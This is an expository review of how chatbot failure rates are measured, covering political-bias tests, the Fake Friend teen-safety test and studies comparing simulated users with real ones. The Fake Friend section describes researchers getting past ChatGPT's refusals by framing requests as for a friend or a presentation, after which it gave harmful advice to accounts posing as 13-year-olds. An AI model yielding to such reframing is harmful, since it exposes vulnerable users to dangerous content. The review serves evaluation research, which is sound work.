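OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports results on a test set and an estimate for real traffic, both graded the same way. The test set has about 500 questions on 100 topics, taken from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural debates. Each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. On border policy, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version opens with the claim that the country is being invaded.

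A GPT-5 model graded every reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for such things as personal political opinions, one-sided coverage and language that escalates the user's slant. Among the older models, o3 and GPT-4o had the worst scores, at 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. When OpenAI applied the same method to a representative sample of production traffic, it estimated that less than 0.01% of all replies showed signs of political bias.

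The 0.107 figure is a score for how biased the replies were, while 0.01% is a share of replies. Dividing one by the other is therefore meaningless and doesn't show that the test exaggerated the problem a thousandfold.

The mix of questions in the test set is also very different from that in real traffic. Two of the five versions of each topic are charged, so charged questions make up about 40% of the test set. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, which it describes as typical of real use, and moderate bias on charged ones. It attributes the low rate of bias in real traffic partly to politically slanted questions being rare there.

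Because political questions are rare, the traffic estimate doesn't show how often ChatGPT's answers to them are biased. Suppose all the biased replies are answers to political questions. If those questions make up 2% of traffic, an overall rate below 0.01% means that fewer than 0.5% of the answers to them are biased. If they make up 0.1%, up to 10% of the answers could be biased.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a sign of bias. Under OpenAI's strict grading rules, even the example answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero for bias. Counting biased replies therefore requires a threshold above zero, and a different threshold would give a different prevalence.

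### Building test prompts from real requests

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, tried to make a political test more realistic by building it out of things people had actually typed. They wanted to know whether models favour one side when users ask for help with writing. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They collected the opening messages of 1.77 million conversations from five datasets, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.
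2. They removed messages that were not in English or were clearly irrelevant, such as programming questions, then had GPT-4 pick out those related to political issues. This left 32,134 messages, or 1.8% of the original total.
3. They grouped similar messages and extracted 212 issues from the groups. They worded each issue in a neutral, a positive and a negative way ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad").
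4. GPT-4 identified about 8,700 of the political messages as requests for writing help. Four annotators replaced the issue in each with a blank and removed other details specific to that issue, along with any phrases that gave the request a political slant. They left the rest alone, including the spelling mistakes. One of the 3,916 distinct templates asks for a "poeem".
5. They put every wording of every issue into every template, which gives 2.49 million prompts.

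Using varied templates helps keep the result from depending on one phrasing. Earlier tests of political bias mostly used multiple-choice questions, and Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that models often take different positions when answering these than when writing free text.

How the user words the issue has a very large effect on the measured rate. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently favourable texts on 67 of the 212 issues with neutral wording, 167 with positive wording and none with negative wording. IssueBench contains equal numbers of prompts with each wording, which suits an experiment but is unlikely to match what users do, so an average over the whole set would not be a meaningful estimate of real use. Röttger and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the three wordings separately.

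Each issue gets the same number of test prompts, although the groups of real messages ranged from 15 to 540 messages. Each user who asked about a popular issue therefore counts for much less than one who asked about an obscure issue. Combining every issue with every template also creates requests that perhaps nobody has ever made, such as one for a very bad and chaotic rap about the Yugoslav Wars. Removing slanted phrases from the templates makes the experiment cleaner, but it leaves out the slant that users bring to real requests.

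Some kinds of request are missing from the prompts. Röttger and colleagues dropped 39 groups of very toxic messages, and nearly 40% of the political messages did not fit into any group. The prompts cover only opening messages in English that ask for help with writing. Writing help accounts for about a quarter of the political messages.

The source datasets also differ greatly. Political messages make up 1.3% of LMSYS-Chat-1M but 37.9% of PRISM, which researchers collected to study people's differing preferences about how models should behave. The mix of topics in a set of "real user prompts" can therefore vary widely depending on who collected them and why.

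### A test with three invented teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) tests how ChatGPT responds to vulnerable teenagers. The Center, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, invented three 13-year-olds: one with depression and suicidal thoughts, one fixated on losing weight, and one drawn to alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each, based on known interests and behaviour of teenagers with these problems. They opened a ChatGPT account in each teenager's name and worked through the prompts in conversations of up to two hours. When ChatGPT refused, they tried saying the request was for a friend or a presentation. They also accepted its offers of further help if they thought this could lead to new harmful content.

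The headline percentage comes from a separate run. The researchers used the API to send each of the 60 prompts 20 times to the version of GPT-4o closest to the one in ChatGPT, and labelled the 1,200 replies by hand. They counted a reply as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour, and 638 replies (53%) met that definition.

The Center also reports that only 36 of the 60 prompts ever got a harmful reply. The other 24 got none in 20 attempts each. All 638 harmful replies were therefore among the 720 replies to those 36 prompts, a rate of 89%. So the result depended mostly on which prompt the researchers sent, and much less on the randomness of the replies. Leaving out the other 24 prompts would have raised the headline rate from 53% to 89%, and adding 60 more like them would have lowered it to 27%. Repeating each prompt doesn't help much with this, because by the design-effect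 formula the 1,200 replies carry about as much information as 80 independent ones at most.

The choice of themes also affects the measured rate. According to Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of the report, 66% of the replies to the eating-disorder prompts were harmful. This implies a rate of about 47% for the other two themes combined.

An enriched sample is the right way to find failures. The Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, described that aim to O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*: "we wanted to test the guardrails". In the test, ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and in two of the three cases it did so within two minutes. Many of these failures were easy to reproduce in the API run. Anyone can also send the same prompts to a later model to check whether it does better.

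In his foreword, Ahmed goes further and argues that it would be wrong to dismiss the results as rare misuse, since they are reproducible and easy to elicit. But a failure can happen almost every time someone asks a certain question and still be rare because hardly anyone asks it. The test has no data on how often teenagers ask ChatGPT such things, which is a question about *w*. O'Brien and Ortutay write more carefully that the stakes are high even if only a small subset of users talk to ChatGPT in this way, which can be true whatever the prevalence is.

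The Center's own key findings state that ChatGPT gave harmful responses to 53% of prompts, but 53% is the share of replies that were harmful. The share of prompts with at least one harmful reply was 60%. Vilcarino (2025), in *AI Gave Them Harmful Advice Half the Time*, says the 1,200 replies came from the conversations with the fake teenagers, when they came from the API run. "Them" in that headline means the researchers, but a reader could easily conclude that half of the advice teenagers get from ChatGPT is harmful.

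OpenAI's reply did not dispute the percentage or the choice of prompts, and O'Brien and Ortutay report that the company did not directly address the findings or ChatGPT's effect on teenagers. OpenAI said that some conversations start out harmless and shift into sensitive territory, and that it was working on "getting these kinds of scenarios right", but it gave no figure for how common such conversations are. The Center for Countering Digital Hate wants lawmakers to make companies publish data on harmful prompts and on how well their safeguards work in real use, which would help to show how common they are.

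## How simulated users differ from real ones

Even a test with the right mix of scenarios gives the wrong rate if its simulated users behave differently from real people in the same situation. For example, a chatbot may resist when a user asks politely once but give in when the user angrily asks for the fifth time. A test whose simulated users never get angry would miss this. The resulting error is in the conditional rate *r*(*z*) in the prevalence formula, so more conversations or better weights will not correct it.

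### How a user simulator works

To run a simulated conversation, a program passes messages back and forth between the chatbot and the user simulator. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, used a typical set-up with five parts:

1. Persona: a short description of the user. It can be as general as "a human user" or fit the scenario, such as an adult who has just found out that they have type 2 diabetes.
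2. Goal: what the user wants from the chatbot, for example a CV for a job as an accounts assistant.
3. Conversation so far: the model receives all the earlier messages each time it has to write a new one.
4. Next message: the model writes one user message. The program sends it to the chatbot, adds the chatbot's reply to the conversation and returns to step 3.
5. Stopping rule: the simulator had to continue until turn 4. After that it could end the conversation by printing a special marker, and the program cut off every conversation after turn 10.

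Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, a Google study of simulated shoppers, express the simulator's task as a probability distribution:

$$P(u_t \mid u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1};\, c)$$

Here *u*<sub>t</sub> is the user's message at turn *t*, the *a*'s are the chatbot's replies, and *c* is the context, such as the persona and goal. A perfect simulator would give each possible next message the same probability it has among real users at that point in the conversation.

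The rule for when a simulated user ends the conversation often gets the least attention, and the rules in two tests leave little room for people who give up. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical triage chatbots, simulated patients could leave before the ten-turn limit, and mostly did so when they were satisfied. Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that the simulated customer in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, ends the conversation only once it has reached its goal.

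Dialogue researchers used simulated users long before language models. Early simulators followed hand-written rules, in which a goal and a list of pending actions determined the user's next move. Researchers used them to train dialogue systems by trial and error.

### Prompted and trained simulators

Most researchers build a simulator by prompting an ordinary assistant, such as GPT-4o, to play a user. Others train a model on messages that people have written. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that assistants make poor simulated users because their developers have trained them to write complete, well-organised and helpful text. Real users tend to put little effort into their messages to chatbots, leaving things out and adding them later.

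Naous and colleagues trained a simulator called UserLM on 343,951 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted in general terms, because a simulator given a detailed summary would just repeat it. UserLM learned to predict each of the user's messages from the summary and the conversation so far, and to print an end marker after the chatbot's last reply. UserLM worked better when it was built from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

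In one test of simulated users, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time, compared with 6% for the larger version of UserLM. A detector of machine-written text rated real users' messages 90% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 80% for UserLM's and 3% for GPT-4o's. Stronger assistant models weren't reliably better at playing the user. GPT-4o did better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of the six tests and worse on the other three.

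GPT-4o also scored lower on maths and coding tasks when UserLM played the user (57.4%) than when another copy of GPT-4o did (74.6%). Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but no real people worked through these tasks in their study, so it could be too low. UserLM often added requirements that were not in the original task, which GPT-4o rarely did as the user, and real people might add fewer than UserLM.

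The developers of HumanLM, another trained simulator, first spent about a month trying to train it on machine-written responses. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe training one model on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same method. The training score rose steadily on the synthetic responses and barely moved on the real ones. To find out why, they measured how predictable each kind of text was to a third model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini's responses were nearly as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own, while real Reddit comments covered a much wider and less predictable range. For example, under a post asking whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives, the prompted models agreed or disagreed for much the same few reasons, but some real people mocked the poster.

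Reddit comments differ from messages to a chatbot, so this gap may be larger or smaller in chatbot conversations. But the experiment suggests that a researcher can't validate a simulator by checking that a second language model produces similar users. The two models may agree because they are both language models.

### Simulated users cause less friction

Liu, Yun and colleagues built a framework called realsim to find out where simulated users go wrong. They selected about 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which someone spent at least four turns on a single task. The conversations cover 16 domains, including cybersecurity, nutrition, job applications and song writing. A language model summarised each task, and seven simulators attempted it with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot. The simulators were UserLM and three other models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 (an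 open model from Google), each run once with the general persona and once with a persona written for the task.

The researchers compared real and simulated users on eight dimensions: what they asked for at each turn, their feedback to the chatbot, their emotions, the personal details they revealed, their knowledge of the subject, the length of their messages, their style and their language errors. The prompted simulators gave much more positive feedback than real people and volunteered more about their relationships, past and plans. They also tended to write more and make fewer errors, although GPT-5.2 with the general persona made about as many errors as real people. In conversations about job applications, real users mostly told the chatbot to write or change something, while the GPT-4o-mini simulator asked how to improve a CV.

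For all three prompted models, the personal details that simulated users revealed were even less like those of real users when they had a detailed persona that fitted the task. A model given the persona of a newly diagnosed diabetic will probably mention the diagnosis, while a real diabetic may ask about breakfast without mentioning it. This matters for safety tests because a chatbot can respond more carefully when a vulnerable user explains their situation unprompted.

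The number of turns shows how little a matching average can mean:

| User | Average turns | Words written per conversation | Correlation with real turns across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.01 | 150 | – |
| UserLM | 7.43 | 90 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general persona | 7.01 | 418 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, general persona | 5.03 | 659 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2, task persona | 7.01 | 2,102 | −0.28 |
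| Gemma 3, general persona | 4.32 | 309 | 0.33 |

Two of the simulators have exactly the same average number of turns as real people. But with GPT-4o-mini, the domains with long real conversations mostly didn't have long simulated ones, and with GPT-5.2 and a task persona the relationship was slightly reversed (last column). The stopping rule also partly determined the average, since it kept every simulated conversation between 4 and 10 turns.

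Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are. This is plausible, though some of the difference they measured could come from the chatbots rather than the users. The simulated users all talked to GPT-4o-mini, while many of the real users talked to older models, which probably satisfied them less. UserLM's good results on most dimensions also need some caution, because it was trained on WildChat, the source of some of the real conversations.

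### Simulated users often stay too long

Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Real or Robotic?*, looked at a single message in much more detail. They gave nine language models the user's opening message and the chatbot's reply from 2,000 English WildChat conversations, and asked them to write the user's next message or indicate that the user had left. Twelve of the researchers wrote 50 prompts for the task, and the 46 that worked reliably produced 828,000 responses across all the models and conversations. The researchers compared these with the real messages on 21 measures of wording, sentence structure, meaning and style.

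The simulated messages had low similarity to the real ones. But two people in the same position would also write different things, so low similarity doesn't by itself show that a simulator is unrealistic. To check this, members of the research team did the same task for 1,273 messages. They matched the original users' sentence structure better than the models did, but not their wording, meaning or style. Predicting what one particular person will say is therefore too strict a test, because a simulator only has to produce the same messages as people do, at about the same rates.

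The choice of prompt affected the results more than the choice of model. The results were similar for another 10,000 conversations each in Chinese and Russian. The models were better at imitating people whose writing already resembled a language model's. This is worrying for studies of delusional thinking, since someone in a manic episode may write very differently from a language model.

The models were worst at simulating users leaving the conversation. Of the 2,000 real users, 1,239 (62%) stopped after the chatbot's first reply, whereas the simulated users continued 87.1% to 98.6% of the time, depending on the model. People also find it hard to predict who will leave, and the researchers did only slightly better than chance. But a simulator can roughly match the overall rate of leaving without predicting which users will leave.

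In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, Kimi K2 kept talking for 20 turns because its instructions did not let it stop. The replies at turn 20 can at best show what happens to people who stay that long. If one user in five left after each reply, only about one in 70 would write a twentieth message.

The nine models that Ivey and colleagues tested date from 2024, and newer models do not always continue conversations for too long. In realsim, Gemma 3 with the general persona stopped after 4.32 turns on average, almost as soon as the program allowed, while the real users continued for seven. The length of a simulated user's conversation seems to depend heavily on the model and the prompt.

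### Three tests with a good and a bad shopping assistant

Meshi and colleagues collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. The researchers secretly sent about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords and dwelt on irrelevant details. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how satisfied or frustrated they had felt at every turn.

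The researchers then built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. One had only a prompt. Another also received three similar human conversations as examples before each message, and they trained the last one on the human conversations. Each simulator held 300 conversations with the good assistant and 300 with the bad one, and went through three tests:

1. Population statistics. The researchers measured such things as the number of turns, the words per turn, how often users rejected a recommendation and how frustrated they seemed. They then compared the distributions for people and for each simulator. The two simulators that used human data came closer to people than the prompted one, but most of their distributions still differed significantly. Two separate groups of people, by contrast, did not differ from each other.

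2. A trained discriminator. A language model learned from labelled examples to estimate the probability that a person had written the user's side of a conversation. Before training it was right 57% of the time, and afterwards 99%. It gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.4%, and even the simulators that used human data did not fool it. A much simpler program that looked only at words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time.

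3. A counterfactual test. The two simulators that used human data saw only conversations with the good assistant, and then had to talk to the bad one. Real participants had been more frustrated with the bad assistant (0.16 on average, against 0.06) and less satisfied (0.23 against 0.38). Both simulators shifted in the same direction. According to Meshi and Goldman (2026), who summarise the study for Google under the same title, the prompted simulator mostly stayed polite and patient. Its prompt had told it to quit if it became too annoyed.

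A simulator can match the overall statistics of real use, pass for a person in a single transcript, or react to the chatbot as people do, and still fail at the other two. If it sent randomly chosen messages from real users, whatever the chatbot had just said, its message lengths and share of complaints would match real use, but it would complain to a good assistant as often as to a bad one. A simulator that wrote the same believable conversation every time could fool a judge who saw one transcript, but it would have none of the variety of real users. One that lost patience when people do, but never made a spelling mistake, would react like a person and still be easy to detect.

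For comparing two chatbots, how a simulated user reacts usually matters most. If it is equally patient with both, the comparison will miss failures that appear only when a user pushes back. It may matter less that the discriminator can tell simulated conversations from real ones, because the differences it detects may not affect the chatbot's replies. The discriminator also seems to learn the habits of particular simulators. When the researchers trained it only on conversations from the prompted simulator, it recognised 4% of conversations from the simulator trained on human data as simulated.

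The counterfactual test is also limited, because it used only one kind of bad assistant and relied on a language model to rate how frustrated users seemed. These ratings agreed only weakly with participants' own reports, although outside human raters did no better. The language model's ratings also exaggerated the difference between the good and bad assistants.

### Fooling a human judge

Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a health chatbot and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a patient simulator that models clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style separately, so it can give the same illness to an anxious patient or a curt one. Fifteen human graders tried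 to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

This is a good result for a simulator, but it doesn't establish that the simulated patients behave like real ones. In the Google study, an untrained language model was also close to chance at telling simulated users from real ones, but the same model became almost perfect with training. The untrained model had therefore missed detectable differences.

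In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), a study of 44 simulated patients for training doctors, participants mistook simulated responses for real ones more often than not, which is worse than they would have done by guessing. Yet an analysis of more than 2,000 turns found that the simulated patients were more formal and more uniform in their vocabulary, while the humans showed more emotional variation. Participants may have been comparing each response with their idea of a patient, which a simulator can match better than some actual patients do.

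Expert judges can also disagree about what is realistic. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared patient responses from two simulators in 41 dialogues. They preferred the new simulator in 46.3% of cases and the old one in 24.4%, but their agreement was only 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.48 in the cases where they gave a definite answer within their own area of expertise. For *SAFE-Teen*, four clinicians helped choose the user simulator by comparing ten conversations they knew were simulated. Such a comparison can show which candidate is better, but not how closely either one resembles a real teenager.

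Matos and colleagues used five simulated patient personas to test how well four language models judged the urgency of 1,164 cases that clinicians had graded, and found that communication style could significantly change a model's assessment. A simulator with too little variety would hide this effect, and in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial of health advice, results varied less with simulated patients than with real participants.

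### Customers who do not buy

The participants in the Google study shopped because researchers had paid them to, and the 451 people who role-played customers in a comparison based on τ-bench also had assigned goals. Chen argues that such comparisons can't show whether a simulator makes decisions like a person with something at stake. His own study used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, all parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of these, 793 ended in a verified payment.

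Chen tested 374 of the conversations, about half of them with eventual buyers. At up to three points in each, he gave Claude the customer's profile and the real conversation up to that point, and had it write the customer's next message. Another prompted model assigned the real and simulated messages each to one of five stages, scored from 0 to 4: resisting, exploring, engaging, considering and deciding. The difference between the two scores shows whether the simulated customer is closer to buying than the real one was.

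For people who never bought anything, the simulated messages were on average 0.40 stages too close to a purchase. For example, one simulated customer asked "How much?" where the real one wrote "Busy". The simulated customers showed resistance 13.5% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the real ones, and considered the offer 40.1% of the time, compared with 21.9%.

For eventual buyers, the average error was only 0.09 stages, which Chen describes as almost exact. But here too, messages were spread differently across the stages. Simulated buyers were considering the offer in 46.6% of messages, compared with 33.7% for real buyers.

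The error also depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a sales pitch, real customers considered the offer 45.3% of the time and simulated ones 75.2%. After a neutral question, the two groups hardly differed. A developer who tuned a sales agent on these simulated customers would therefore probably get one that pitches too much.

Chen then tried to fix this by telling the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. The average error across all customers fell from +0.24 to −0.04. But the error was now +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, so the gap between the two groups was almost as large as before. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested, but not for the right customers, and that prompting can't solve the problem.

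Simulated customers can seem more eager than real non-buyers and more reluctant than real buyers even if the simulator is perfect, so this gap alone doesn't show that a simulator is inaccurate. Suppose 100 customers have had identical conversations up to a certain point. Fifty of them, who will eventually buy, now ask about the price. The other fifty, who won't buy, say that they are busy. A perfect simulator would write each message half the time, which matches the 100 customers as a whole but neither group alone. Real customers know things about their own intentions that the conversation so far doesn't reveal, and no simulator can recover them from the text.

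The average error over all customers in their real proportions is therefore more useful. Non-buyers make up 72% of the full set of conversations, and with that weight the average error is about +0.31 for the ordinary prompt and +0.02 for the one that allowed disengagement. So the simulated customers were too keen under the ordinary prompt, and the new prompt seems to have fixed most of that on average. It may still produce the wrong reactions to particular sales tactics, and the estimate comes from only 200 conversations.

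The study covers one service in one culture. No human checked the stages the language model assigned, although the same pattern appeared with a model from another company. Chen returned to the real conversation after every simulated message, so the results don't show whether a simulated customer who has turned the agent down once would still refuse three messages later.

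## Whether scores obtained with simulated users hold for real users

To find out whether scores obtained with simulated users hold for real users, researchers have to run the same test with people and compare the scores. Comparing simulated messages with real ones isn't enough, because a simulator that writes unlike any person can still rank chatbots correctly, and one that writes much like a person can give misleading scores.

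Results from simulated and real users can agree in level, in ranking, and in type of failure. Suppose one chatbot solves 60% of the problems that real customers bring to it, and another solves 50%. If the figures with simulated customers are 80% and 70%, the ranking is right but the level is wrong. If they are 60% and 50%, both are right, but a chatbot may still fail simulated customers for different reasons than real ones. The first chatbot may fail real customers because it misunderstands vague requests, and simulated ones because it skips a step in a long procedure. Estimating how often a chatbot fails requires agreement on level, choosing between two chatbots requires only agreement on ranking, and fixing one requires agreement on type of failure.

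The evidence best supports using simulated users to rank chatbots, at least when the chatbots differ a lot. Simulated scores are often too high or too low, and the little evidence on failure types suggests that simulated and real users run into substantially different ones. All of these comparisons used paid participants, so Chen's objection about people with nothing at stake applies here too.

### Success rates with simulated and human customers

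Each τ-bench task gives the simulated customer an instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The customer-service agent can look up and change records in the company's database, and must follow a set of policies. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the required state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people. Three separate groups each worked through the same 165 airline and retail tasks, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

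The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often, up to 77.8%, with most of the general-purpose models that played customers. The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving complete information early and staying cooperative when it made mistakes. In one task, a participant returning an air purifier gave details only when the agent asked and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, needed three.

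Four simulators that their developers had trained to imitate users or to behave more like people, including UserLM, instead lowered the agent's success below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complicated instructions, since UserLM sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. A lower score with a trained simulator is therefore not necessarily more realistic. Because the error can go in either direction, researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

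The choice of simulator can change the score considerably, even among capable general-purpose models. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran all 115 retail tasks of τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent and four different models as the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers couldn't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was better at the role or had seen the tasks in training. Two developers who tested the same agent with different simulated customers could therefore report scores almost nine points apart, and if they tested different agents, the difference between simulators alone could reverse the agents' ranking.

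Simulators are often also used to rate the conversation afterwards. Participants in the τ-bench study filled in a survey after each task, and language models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task success.

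People also disagreed with the program that checks the database. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The people may sometimes have been wrong, since a customer can't see whether the agent has changed the wrong order, but the program can also reject a reasonable solution that the test's designers didn't foresee. So even a simulator that reproduced the 63.6% exactly would not show how often customers leave satisfied.

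### Realistic behaviour and accurate scores

Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons into one number, the User-Sim Index. It is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

The four *D* scores compare the behaviour of simulated and human customers: how they express themselves, how they give out information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors. Each *D* score averages several simple measures, such as the share of messages with a polite phrase. If a measure has the value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is

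$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings match people's.

ECE, the expected calibration error, concerns the level of the success rates. The researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and computed

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

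where *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of tasks in group *b*, *N* is the total, and the two *p*'s are the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. Using absolute differences keeps an overestimate on easy tasks from cancelling an underestimate on hard ones.

When the researchers compared the groups of participants with each other, the index was 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. The components are more informative than the total, as a few of the 31 simulators show:

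| Customer | Behaviour (average of the four *D* scores) | Calibration error, percentage points | User-Sim Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 58 | 33.9 | 62.1 |
| UserLM | 55 | 14.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved less like a person than any other model in the table, yet it gave success rates as close to the human ones as a second group of people did. GPT-5.1 behaved much more like a person, but its calibration error was twice as large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest error of all 31 simulators, so luck may account for some of its result. A researcher who chose by the overall index would still choose GPT-5.1 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is the wrong choice for estimating success rates.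 Zhou and colleagues advise reporting the components of the index separately.

Like Naous and colleagues, the researchers found that a more capable model isn't reliably a better simulator. They compared the index with each model's position on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes, and found a reliable link only within OpenAI's GPT series. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the smaller and older Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8.

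Zhou and colleagues also tried to improve a simulator by changing its prompt. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 percentage points. The experiment was small and tested only one prompt, so a better prompt may exist. Still, it shows that making a simulator more human-like in some respects can make its scores less accurate.

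### Errors that depend on the task and the user

A simulated score that matches the human average may still be wrong for particular tasks or groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated and human customers on 18 retail tasks, chosen by difficulty. They ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the average success rate with simulated customers was exactly 50%. The human customers came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups, and each did four tasks with the same agent.

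Participants in the United States succeeded 45.2% of the time, which is fairly close to 50%. But they succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where the simulated customers had never succeeded, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. The calibration error was 15.1 percentage points.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably exists because the researchers selected tasks that had failed. A task with a true success rate of 30% still fails five times in a row about 17% of the time. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the 18 tasks with a slightly less polite simulator, 11 of them moved to a different difficulty level. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain by selection, but it is based on only three tasks.

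The differences between groups of users are more worrying. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of the first group's tasks and 39.4% of the second's. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from just 22 people. Because the two groups differed in both dialect and race, the study can't show whether dialect, race or something associated with them caused the difference.

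The simulated result of 50% was therefore almost exactly right for one group and about 11 points too high for the other, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points respectively. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group the study recruited outside the United States, the error was 18.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian participants, 17.6 for Nigerians, 15.6 for Kenyans and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. The order of the countries is uncertain because the statistical tests covered success rates, not calibration errors, and success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

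Whether a simulated score matches the real one depends on the target population. Telling the simulator which population it belongs to doesn't reliably make the score more accurate. When the researchers gave it an Indian name and said it came from Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points. When they used Kenyan names and Nairobi instead, the error for Kenyan participants rose by 8.6 points.

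### A trial of health advice

A much larger study found similar problems when people asked chatbots for medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a trial in which 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might be relevant.

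The researchers randomly assigned people to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. They collected 600 responses for each of the four groups. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
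|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did no worse than the people with chatbots at choosing a course of action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. A developer who had tested only the models would have expected chatbots to help a great deal. Tests with simulated patients gave a more realistic estimate of how often people would name a relevant condition, but it was still far too high.

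Simulated patients' scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find hard. For each chatbot, the researchers fitted a line predicting people's score on a scenario from the simulated patients' score. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference between two scenarios in simulation corresponds to a ten-point difference for people. For choosing a course of action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20, and only the first was clearly above zero. For naming conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation had no predictive value.

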